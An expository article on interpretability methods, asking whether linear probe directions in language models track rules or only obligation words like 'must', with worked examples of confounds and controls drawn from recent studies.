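# Do directions in language models represent rules, or only the words that express them?

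## What would it mean for a language model to represent a rule?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Interpretability researchers study these values and look for patterns in them, such as one that appears when the text concerns a city, a false statement, or a forbidden act. In 2026 several groups looked for patterns that correspond to rules. They all face the same difficulty. Words such as "must", "forbidden" and "morally" are far more common in sentences about rules than elsewhere, so a pattern that seems to correspond to a rule may only correspond to the words. Most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. These models have up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

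### From a sentence to a direction

A language model given the sentence "People here must queue." first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. We will assume that the tokens here are the four words and the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of computing steps called layers. The vector for a given token after a given layer is a hidden state (also called the "residual stream"). Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it produces 160 hidden states for our five tokens. A person can't tell what a hidden state means by looking at its numbers.

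*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "queue" can take up information from "must", but not the reverse. Then a small neural network transforms the hidden state at each token separately. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the last layer, so any information from the sentence that affects the prediction has to reach that hidden state. This is why many studies of rules examine the last token.

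A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. A researcher might collect a few hundred sentences that state a rule and a few hundred that do not, and record the hidden state at the last token of each, after a chosen layer. She then fits one weight to each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for the rule sentences and low for the others. The probe receives only the hidden states, not the sentences. A label's decodability is how well the probe predicts it on sentences outside the training set. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

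The probe's weights form a vector with as many entries as a hidden state. This vector is a direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's score. Treating a concept as a direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes as the claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Researchers can also obtain a direction in other ways, such as subtracting the average hidden state of one class from that of the other.

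### Four things that "representing a rule" can mean

If a probe succeeds, what it has found depends on the contrast in its training data. "Rule status" is a convenient name for how a text or an act relates to a rule, and it covers at least four different contrasts.

| What the hidden state would carry | Example | What the probe must tell it apart from |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: the text presents the matter as one of rules | "Given the rule that people must queue, is this acceptable?" | "Given the effect on the others, is this acceptable?" |
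| Compliance: the act keeps or breaks a rule | "He walked past the line and boarded first." | "He joined the end of the line and boarded last." |
| Kind of norm: moral, legal, etiquette and so on | "Interrupting the speaker is rude." | "Robbing the speaker is wrong." |
| Application: the verdict follows from a rule in the prompt | "Delete records within 90 days. The firm kept them for 400." | "Delete records within 500 days. The firm kept them for 400." |

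A probe for framing detects how someone asks a question. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses paired questions much like those in the first row, and it notes that a model whose hidden states separate them has distinguished two ways of asking but has not thereby adopted a moral theory. Framing also doesn't determine whether an act complies with the rule, because a person can ask a rule-framed question about an innocent act or a guilty one. Shi therefore balanced framing and compliance in the data.

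A signal for compliance also does not show that the model is applying the rule it has been given. The ninety-day example comes from *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes and guard models (classifiers that screen what another model receives or produces). A guard correctly flagged the firm that kept data for 400 days, but it also flagged the same firm after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or deleted it. Many breaches simply sound bad, and a detector can succeed on the second row of the table by responding to that. A model can also find the right rule without judging by it. One guard cited the position of the governing clause correctly in more than nine cases out of ten, yet rarely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped that clause for its permissive counterpart.

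A model may also hold information about which kind of norm applies but make little use of it in reaching a verdict. A norm here is any standard by which people judge conduct, whether of morality, law, prudence or good manners. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) could identify the kind of norm at stake from their models' hidden states. But the attention heads that influenced verdicts on moral matters had much the same effect on verdicts about rude remarks or risky shortcuts.

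### Rules, habits and definitions

"People here queue" describes what people do, while "People here must queue" states a standard that still applies on a morning when everyone pushes ahead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference with his practice theory of social rules. As *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022) presents it, a group has a rule requiring some act, such as men removing their hats on going indoors, if enough members regularly do it and enough of them have an attitude of acceptance towards the pattern. Perry, in *The Internal Aspect of Social Rules*, calls the conduct the external aspect of the rule and the attitude its internal aspect. On Hart's account, people express this attitude partly by criticising those who deviate. People also regularly stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, but that is a habit, not a rule. Ronald Dworkin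 and others have criticised the theory, though one can reject it and still accept that habits and rules differ.

Common conduct and permitted conduct largely coincide in everyday examples, so on most test sets a direction that separated usual acts from unusual ones would look like a direction for rules. Some behavioural evidence suggests that models fail to distinguish the two. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer model among model agents that shared their reasoning only with those that followed a hidden norm, such as putting a certain symbol in every message. The agents also had habits that nobody enforced. With help from a second model that inferred the norm from transcripts, the newcomer copied the habits along with the norm, and it kept copying them when the researchers penalised it for doing so. The experiment did not examine hidden states, but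 it suggests that behaviour that conforms to a rule is weak evidence that a model has separated the rule from the surrounding habits.

Philosophers also distinguish regulative rules, which govern conduct that exists anyway, from constitutive rules, which create the thing they are about. Queuing rules are regulative. "A ball over the line counts as out" is constitutive because it doesn't tell anyone what to do, and no ball could be out without some such rule. The two kinds often work together. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a learning agent with constitutive norms that determine, from labels on a situation, whether the agent has committed a violation. Constitutive rules don't need words like "must", so a probe trained on commands and prohibitions might miss them entirely and still score perfectly on its own test set.

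### Three claims of rising strength

Decodability is the weakest claim: a probe can predict the label from the hidden state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states the underlying condition in terms of information theory. The information that an internal state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Any value above zero satisfies the condition, which is not much to ask. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. It carries information about the streets, and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because its owner navigates by it, whereas nothing that the owner does depends on what it reveals about ink. Hidden states carry a great deal of incidental information in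 the same way, including which words the prompt contained. Part of the confusion is verbal. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state a "representation", a thinner sense than explanations of a model's behaviour require.

A stronger claim is that the direction tracks the rule itself rather than something that accompanies it. Research on truth shows that the two can be confused. Earlier researchers had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had found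 something that coincided with truth only in affirmative sentences.

The stand-in for a rule can be something other than a word, such as sentiment. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction to separate positive from negative film reviews, then used it to separate compliant from violating cases in 20 regulatory domains. Its average AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.952 for the direction they fitted on compliance cases. The small gap leaves little room for anything specific to rules, though I would not conclude from it that the compliance direction is a sentiment direction. For the simplest stand-in, the identity of a word, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *Conditional probing*, which is to measure only what the hidden state adds to a prediction that already takes the word into account.

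The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction. Researchers test this by adding the direction to hidden states (steering) or removing it (ablation) and observing whether the answers change. The change must depend on the information the direction carries. Someone could use Yetman's map to soak up spilled milk, for example, without using its information about streets. Harding also requires that misrepresentation be possible, meaning that the hidden state can be wrong about the property. If a model wrongly passes the firm that kept its records for 400 days, and the direction guides the verdict, then the hidden state should lie on the compliant side.

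These claims increase in strength only if the last includes the one before it. A model could use a direction that tracks the word "must", and steering along it would then change the answers. The evidence on truth directions, for example, is mixed. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moved the hidden state of a premise along a truth direction and examined where a related statement then fell along it. Their results suggest that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences from its context. But context irrelevant to a statement's truth often shifted the probes' outputs too.

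### How the standards for belief carry over

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four stricter standards for a related question, whether a model has anything like beliefs. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Accuracy requires that what researchers decode be mostly right on questions the model should get right. Coherence requires that it be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations. Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, and use requires that the representation affect the output as a belief would. No single standard is enough, because probes selected for accuracy alone failed on negations, and many structures other than beliefs are also coherent.

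Accuracy is the hardest of these standards to apply to rules. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same standards to emotions in models and finds no direct analogue for accuracy, since an emotion is neither true nor false. Accuracy applies more clearly to some questions about rules than to others. It applies in full to whether 400 days exceeds a limit of 90, because that is arithmetic. There is no comparable way to check whether a remark offends against morality or only against manners, so Liga and colleagues relied on the agreement of five annotators.

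Coherence would require a direction for rules to place "Everyone must queue" close to "Nobody may skip the queue", because they impose the same duty, and to place "Nobody has to queue" elsewhere. Uniformity would require the same direction to work for traffic law, hospital procedure and table manners. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a pragmatic standard, because a model might track truth differently in different subjects, but researchers would then struggle to measure it. The same could hold for rules. A probe that fails to transfer to a new subject has not found a general direction for rules, but the model may still represent the rules in that subject in another way.

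### The rival hypothesis: a detector of words

The main rival hypothesis is that the direction responds to words that correlate with the label in the data, which researchers call a lexical confound. This is compatible with the label being decodable, and even with the model using the direction, but it contradicts the second claim and makes definite predictions. The signal should disappear when the cue word is removed but the rule remains, as in "The line starts behind the lady in the blue coat". It should still appear when the word is present but there is no rule, as in "The train must have left by now". Changing 90 days to 500 should barely move the score, even though it reverses the verdict, because the cue words stay the same.

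A further prediction is that a plain list of words should do as well as the probe. Shi's results partly support this. On test questions built from the same templates as the training data, the probe for framing was right every time. On 32 hand-written items with new phrasings, it scored 0.594, while a hand-specified keyword detector scored 0.750. Two classifiers trained on word statistics did no better than chance on these items, so the probe may have learned something beyond the wording of its templates. But 0.594 is only 19 of 32 items, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five.

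Liga and colleagues found more direct support for the rival explanation, a word detector, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few features from a large learned set. The features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the prompt was about. However, the attention heads in the same study contributed to moral verdicts with or without the word. The word-detector explanation can therefore be right for some components of a model but not others.

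A direction might also detect the vocabulary of obligation in general rather than a rule, in which case it would respond to "forbidden" or "required" after training on "must" alone. New phrasings usually wouldn't reveal this, because they tend to draw on the same vocabulary. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to keep the vocabulary fixed and change only what the rule requires.

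## How is a direction found, and how can words alone produce one?

To find a direction for rules, a researcher might put "Visitors must sign the book" in one set of texts and "Visitors often sign the book" in another. Whatever method she uses, the resulting direction can reflect any difference between the two sets that shows in the hidden states, including the difference between the words "must" and "often".

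### Choosing the texts, the token and the layer

Many researchers write their texts in pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever the two have in common. Both of our sentences concern visitors and a book, so subtraction largely removes that topic but leaves the word "must", which occurs in only one of them.

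The next choice is which token's hidden state to use. Like many studies of rules, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses the last token in the prompt, whose hidden state can include information from all the earlier tokens. But that hidden state also carries information about the last token itself. If rule texts tend to end in one word and other texts in another, the direction may separate the two endings. Giving every text the same ending avoids this problem but doesn't remove differences earlier in the text. Some researchers average the hidden states over all tokens instead of using only the last one.

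Finally, she has to choose a layer. Researchers usually compute a direction after every layer and keep the one that works best. The best layer can depend on the method. For Llama-3.1-8B, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, plots one method's results at layer 14, another's at layer 20 and a third's at layer 26. She should choose the layer using different texts from those used for the final score, because the best of the model's 32 layers will score well partly by luck.

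### Two ways to compute the direction

The simpler method is the difference of means, which needs no training:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average hidden state of the rule texts and μ₋ that of the others. To score a new text with hidden state h, the researcher projects h onto the direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

score(h) = d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ

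She then needs a threshold above which a text counts as a rule. A natural choice is the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes.

The other common method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability that the text is a rule:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

A fitting procedure searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable. It usually also penalises large weights, which is called regularisation and keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training set. Some entries of a hidden state vary far more than others, so researchers often standardise them first. They subtract each entry's mean m and divide by its standard deviation s:

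xⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

The fitted weights then apply to standardised entries, and comparing them directly with a difference of means would be a mistake. Substituting the formula for xⱼ into the weighted sum shows that the weight on the original entry hⱼ is

vⱼ = wⱼ / sⱼ

and that the remaining terms are constants, which move the threshold but not the direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion before comparing directions. Many studies also divide a direction by its own length. This has no effect on which texts score higher than others, so the AUROC stays the same. Length does matter in steering, where the researcher has to decide how much of the direction to add.

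Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data because they solve different problems. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the logistic direction a filter, because the concept is easiest to read from it, and the difference of means a pattern, because hidden states move along it when the concept changes. A filter may separate the classes better, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this is most likely when the class averages are a poor guide to where the classes divide.

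But a filter can also point away from the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case in which the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for another feature, which varies independently of truth. That feature adds noise to any score along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces the noise by tilting its direction away from the truth direction, which a difference of means does not do.

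The difference of means may also be more stable than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability* split its topics into halves, fitted a direction on each half and measured how well the two directions agreed. For English text at the last token, agreement in one model was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. In another model, the figures were 0.877 and 0.676. The study fixed the regularisation strength in advance and did not choose the layer to suit the probe, so a different set-up might narrow the gap. A stable direction can still be confounded, since a word that accompanies rules in both halves of the data will contribute to both directions.

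### A direction made mostly of "must"

A small example shows how a direction can reflect a word more than a rule. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, (r, 3k), where r is 1 if the text states a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and k is 1 if the text contains the word "must" and 0 if it doesn't. The factor of 3 means that the word changes the hidden state more than the rule does. Suppose also that half the texts state rules, and that "must" occurs in 90% of those texts and 10% of the others.

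The average hidden state is (1, 2.7) for rules and (0, 0.3) for the rest, so the difference of means is (1, 2.4). The score of a text is r + 2.4 × 3k, or r + 7.2k. The average scores are 7.48 and 0.72, so the threshold midway between them is 4.1.

| Text | Share of data | Hidden state | Score | Verdict at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with "must": "Dogs must stay on the lead." | 45% | (1, 3) | 8.2 | Rule (right) |
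| Rule without it: "Dogs stay on the lead here, or they leave." | 5% | (1, 0) | 1.0 | Not a rule (wrong) |
| Other text with "must": "It must have rained last night." | 5% | (0, 3) | 7.2 | Rule (wrong) |
| Other text without it: "It rained last night." | 45% | (0, 0) | 0 | Not a rule (right) |

The probe is right 90% of the time on data like these, and its AUROC is 0.99. Yet its accuracy is 0% on texts where the word and the rule disagree, even though the hidden state perfectly records which texts are rules. A researcher who looked only at the overall scores would have no reason to suspect this failure.

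Now suppose the researcher keeps the same model but chooses different texts, so that "must" occurs in half of the rules and half of the other texts. The averages become (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), their difference is (1, 0), and accuracy is 100% on all four kinds of text.

The general reason is visible in the model of hidden states that *Shaping & Monitoring Models* uses. It treats a hidden state as the sum of a part due to the concept, a part due to some other feature, and noise. If the concept adds the vector c to a hidden state, a word adds the vector u, and the word occurs at rates p₊ and p₋ in the two classes, then

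d = c + (p₊ − p₋) u

In the example this is (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 3), which gives (1, 2.4) again. The second term is zero only if the word is equally common in both classes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models* therefore assumes that the other feature varies independently of the concept in the data used to find the direction, but "must" does not.

With these numbers, "must" would determine the probe's output even if it occurred in only 56% of rules and 44% of other texts. But the probe would then be right only 56% of the time, and nobody would report that as a success. Confounds are dangerous when they correlate strongly with the label, because the probe then scores well.

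Logistic regression would do better on the 90% data. The entry r separates the classes without error, so a lightly regularised fit would end up close to (1, 0). This depends on the training set containing some rules without "must" and some other texts with it. If the word occurred in every rule and nowhere else, no fitting method could learn from the data to distinguish rules from the word. The only hidden states would be (1, 3) and (0, 0), and logistic regression would return a direction proportional to (1, 3). Standardising first would give (1, 1/3), which puts rules without "must" and other texts with it exactly on the threshold, so the probe couldn't classify either.

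### What else can accompany a rule

Modal verbs such as "must" and "should" are the obvious confound, but a set of texts about rules offers several others.

| Confound | How it can produce a direction | A text that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | Many rules contain one, so the direction detects the verb | "The keys must be in the car." |
| The word "rule" | Questions about rules tend to name them, so the direction detects the name | "As a rule, he skips breakfast." |
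| Templates and prefixes | Texts of one class share an opening or ending, so the direction detects the fixed wording | The same question in new wording |
| Source dataset and format | One class comes from statutes and the other from news, so style and layout reveal the label | The preamble of a statute |
| Negation | Prohibitions and reports of breaches often contain "not" or "without" | "He did not park on the pavement." |
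| How bad the act sounds | Breaches in the data tend to be harmful, so the direction detects harm or a negative tone | "She fed the pigeons", where a by-law forbids it |
| Topic | Rules cluster in subjects such as tax and traffic | "The tax office is on the second floor." |
| Length | Legal rules run longer than everyday remarks, and hidden states carry information about position in the text | "No smoking." |

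The main confound depends on the kind of rule status being probed. A probe for framing is most easily confounded by templates and the word "rule", and Shi's templates for questions about rules and consequences raise this problem. A probe for compliance is more easily confounded by negation and by how bad the act sounds, as the film-review direction of Sadhu and colleagues showed.

A direction built from a model's own judgments can also encode the words the model answers with. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) computed a direction from cases in which models judged answers correct or incorrect by replying "Yes" or "No". It then added the direction to hidden states and measured the change in the gap between the two replies' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). Adding one unit moved the gap towards "correct" by 2.39. The effect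 fell to 1.30 when the models had to reply "A" or "B" instead, and to 0.46 with the letters swapped. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore influenced the judgment in every format, but much of its original effect depended on the words "Yes" and "No".

A direction can be built from words alone, without contrasting texts. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* constructs one from the weights that a model uses to produce its output. This direction contrasts cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with words such as "The" and "Paris", which the model tends to use to begin invented answers.

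The confounds in the table also differ in how fully a researcher can remove them. She can equalise length or layout without changing any rule. But removing "must" from "Visitors must sign the book" leaves "Visitors sign the book", which may no longer state a rule. Experiments on obligation words are hard to interpret because these words both accompany the rule and help to state it.

### How strongly obligation words affect answers

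Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to about 440 everyday sentences that carried no obligation, then asked models whether each sentence expressed one. Adding the verb raised GPT-4o's rate of positive answers from 2% to 98%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 0% to 54%, and those of four other models from 1–4% to 86–96%. Averaged over models, "must" produced positive answers 86% of the time and "have to" 64%.

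One of the altered sentences was "I must play with the boy's cars." This sentence arguably does express some sort of obligation, so a model that answers "yes" has not clearly made a mistake. People also respond to the verb. When Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate such sentences, adding "must" raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable, since the people's scale started at 1 and GPT-4o's first average is below that, but GPT-4o's increase is too much larger for the scale to explain. Models also gave mostly positive answers to sentences with "must not", but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because "must not" states a prohibition, which is also a duty.

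Other results in the study suggest that the verb affects how models label a sentence more than what they conclude from it. When asked whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the verb. In 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation, the verb made little difference to whether models answered that the person still had to comply. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason cut the average rate of positive answers for everyday sentences with the verb from 88% to 28%. Most of the models date from 2024, and the study did not examine hidden states. Still, a probe direction trained on models' own labels of obligation could inherit their sensitivity to the verb.

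In more recent models, obligation verbs can also affect actions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the verb describing what the regulation did. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose a certified supplier when the prompt mentioned no fine.

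| Wording of the regulation | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "requires" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "expects" | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| "recommends" | 8 | 78 | 100 |
| "encourages" | 0 | 78 | 100 |
| States only that a regulation exists | 60 | 71 | 96 |

Grok complied far less often when the prompt used "recommends" instead of "expects". DeepSeek's compliance fell by much less, and GPT-OSS's did not change. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of 10 or even 20 points could be chance. But Grok's drop was far larger, and DeepSeek's recurred at all three levels of fine the researchers tested. A fine can also outweigh the verb, since Grok complied in every "recommends" trial when the prompt described a large and likely fine.

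A regulation that recommends certified suppliers permits the others, so a careful human buyer might also choose the cheap ones. This result is therefore not evidence that Grok responds to words instead of rules. The last row of the table is also evidence against the idea that Grok simply detects obligation words. That wording contains no obligation verb, yet Grok complied in 60% of trials, far more often than under "recommends". It seems that Grok took "recommends" to mean it had a choice, whereas the bare mention of a regulation didn't make clear whether it had one.

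In a cleaner test, Okamoto and colleagues also varied the name of the penalty while keeping its amount and likelihood the same. With a medium penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials when the prompt used the word "fine" and in 28% when it used "charge". The researchers suggest that pricing words make a penalty seem like a cost that one may choose to pay. But "surcharge" is also a pricing word, and the model complied in 60% of trials that used it. With 25 trials for each word, the safest reading is that some words may matter, but without a clear pattern.

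Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* that obligation words can also matter very little. They showed six models two equally qualified candidates who differed in attributes such as race, and asked either what each candidate should get or what each was likely to get in the real world. Their main measure is the share of equal verdicts under the first question minus the share under the second, so a model that answers both the same way scores about zero. In a simplified test with 20 scenarios in each of six domains, they removed single words from the questions.

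Removing "should" changed every model's average score by less than 0.03. Removing "likely" lowered the score by between 0.16 and 0.28 in two Claude models and Qwen3-32B, and from 0.51 to 0.06 in GPT-OSS 120B. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the question with "should" was still recognizable as a question about what ought to happen because it also called the model the "sole decision maker". Without "likely", the other question had only "In the real world" to mark it as a prediction.

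The experiment measured answers rather than hidden states, but it suggests a risk in building data for a probe. Deleting the most obvious obligation word may leave another phrase that separates the classes just as well. A direction found after "should" is deleted might represent only the phrase "sole decision maker".

### When the dataset reveals the label

Features of a dataset other than its wording can also reveal its labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a claim with the same structure as the claim about rules, that models have separate internal states for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each of deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation), with each kind drawn from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100%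 accuracy.

Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so a probe for the source benchmark had identical labels and was necessarily also 100% accurate. The abduction problems offered two possible answers and the others four, which would be enough to identify the abduction problems. But the probe still did almost perfectly on the two benchmarks with four answers, so it could also have used differences in vocabulary, style or subject.

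Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict the hidden states from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Source and kind of reasoning coincide, so removing everything that a linear regression can predict from the source also removes the average difference between the three kinds. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did have an internal state for deduction. The study acknowledges that the procedure may discard signal, and it proposes removing only the number of options and the length as a milder test. The steering test added little evidence, because it used at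 most 15 problems. Moving hidden states from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of earlier mistakes, compared with 31.7% for random directions, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study does establish that the original score of 100% was uninformative. A data set that takes its rules from a legal code and its other sentences from a newspaper would have the same defect. The probe could succeed by recognising legal prose, and subtracting the source afterwards could not show whether the probe had also found anything about rules.

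Comparing a probe's score with that of a classifier given only the surface facts makes the problem easier to see. *How Language Models Choose Sides* makes this comparison for probes that predicted which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.97, while a classifier given only the type of instruction, the styles involved and the direction of the conflict reached 0.800. The probe's advantage was therefore 17 points over this classifier, compared with 47 over guessing. In the reasoning study, a classifier given only the source of each problem would have scored 100%, so the probe could not have done better.

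## How can the effect of a rule be told apart from the effect of its words?

A probe that separates rules from other texts with 95% accuracy might track rules, words, or both. To tell these cases apart, researchers use controls that compare the probe with another classifier, change the texts, or intervene on the model. Each control eliminates some explanations but not others.

### Classifiers that see only the words

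The cheapest control is to train a second classifier on the same texts and labels but give it word counts instead of hidden states. Most studies use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text (and often the pairs of adjacent words) and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. Logistic regression then predicts the label from the weighted counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both this classifier and the policy of always guessing the commonest label. It therefore reports the difference:

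gain = best probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

How much hidden states improve on word counts depends heavily on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's safety training, because these texts have distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and hidden states 0.97. Phrases such as "not bad" help explain the gap, since their meaning depends on how the words combine.

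If "must" and rules coincide in the test set, word counts and a probe that tracks rules will both score well, so a small gain over word counts does not show that a probe relies on words. Test texts with misleading words are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify the capabilities that a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deceptive wording. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time and the text-only classifiers 83–86%. On the deceptive requests, the probe was right 60% of the time and the classifiers 36–39%. The probe had information that the classifiers lacked, but its 34-point drop suggests that it also used some of the same cues.

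A probe could also beat a TF-IDF classifier on new phrasings just by recognising synonyms. A classifier trained on "must" can't use "obliged" if that word wasn't in its training data, whereas a language model's hidden states for the two words may be similar. A hand-written list of obligation words removes much of this advantage, and this kind of baseline outscored Shi's framing probe.

### Random labels

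Another worry is that the probe itself has learned the task, using hidden states that say little about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

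selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, which is an argument for using linear probes, as most studies of rules do.

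Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer relied more on the identity of each word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the same test to 25 models. Probes accurately identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical features such as plural and past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

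Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that hidden states contain no information about the random labels. Hidden states usually encode which word they represent, and the word determines its label, so a high control score can reflect information in the hidden states as well as the probe's ability to memorize labels.

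Random labels have a more basic limitation when testing for rules, because they reveal memorisation but not confounding. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to classify emotions on a task where guessing gives 10%. The probe reached 63.6% with the real training labels and 10.6% with shuffled ones, but a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, reached 54.6% with the real labels. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the text, including the words that give the label away, so a probe that detected only words would also pass this test.

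### Crossing the rule with the wording

Changing the texts addresses confounding directly. In a minimal pair, two texts differ only in what is being studied. The pair with limits of 90 and 500 days is a good example. "Visitors must sign the book" and "Visitors often sign the book" are a weaker pair because they differ only in the suspected confound.

A factorial design varies the rule and the wording independently, so that every combination occurs equally often.

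| | States a rule | States no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "must" | "You must take your shoes off inside." | "You must try the cake." |
| Contains no obligation word | "Shoes off inside." | "The cake is good." |

Let s(r, k) be the average score of a cell, where r is 1 for a rule and k is 1 for "must". The researcher can then calculate two separate effects:

effect of the rule = ½ [s(1,1) − s(0,1) + s(1,0) − s(0,0)]

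effect of the word = ½ [s(1,1) − s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(0,0)]

For the direction made mostly of "must" in the previous section, these are 1 and 7.2. She should also look at the cells separately. If the probe separates rules from other texts only when "must" is present, it responds to the combination of a rule and "must", not to rules in general.

A factorial design controls only for the factors it crosses. Shi crossed the framing of a question with the verdict, using 180 training examples in each cell. This prevents a direction found for framing from actually being a direction for approval. But each framing had its own template, so the design could not separate the framing from the template's words. The table above has a similar gap, because its rules are about shoes and its other texts are about cake. A real experiment would need many topics in every cell.

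Researchers can also leave some vocabulary or templates out of the training data. They might train a probe on "must" and "forbidden", then test it on "required" and "off limits". Failure would show that the probe depended on the training words, but a probe that succeeded could still be detecting obligation vocabulary in general. Translation, covered in a later section, replaces nearly every word but has the same weakness, because the translated text still contains words of obligation.

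### Texts without the keywords

A stricter approach is to leave out the vocabulary. A study of emotion has done this more thoroughly than any study of rules in this area so far. Earlier researchers had looked for emotion in language models using phrases such as "I was devastated", so their probes might have detected only the word "devastated". For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), the clinical psychologist Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that convey emotions only through events and behaviour. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three unrelated subjects. Grief, for example, arises from a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, so the subject alone does not reveal the emotion.

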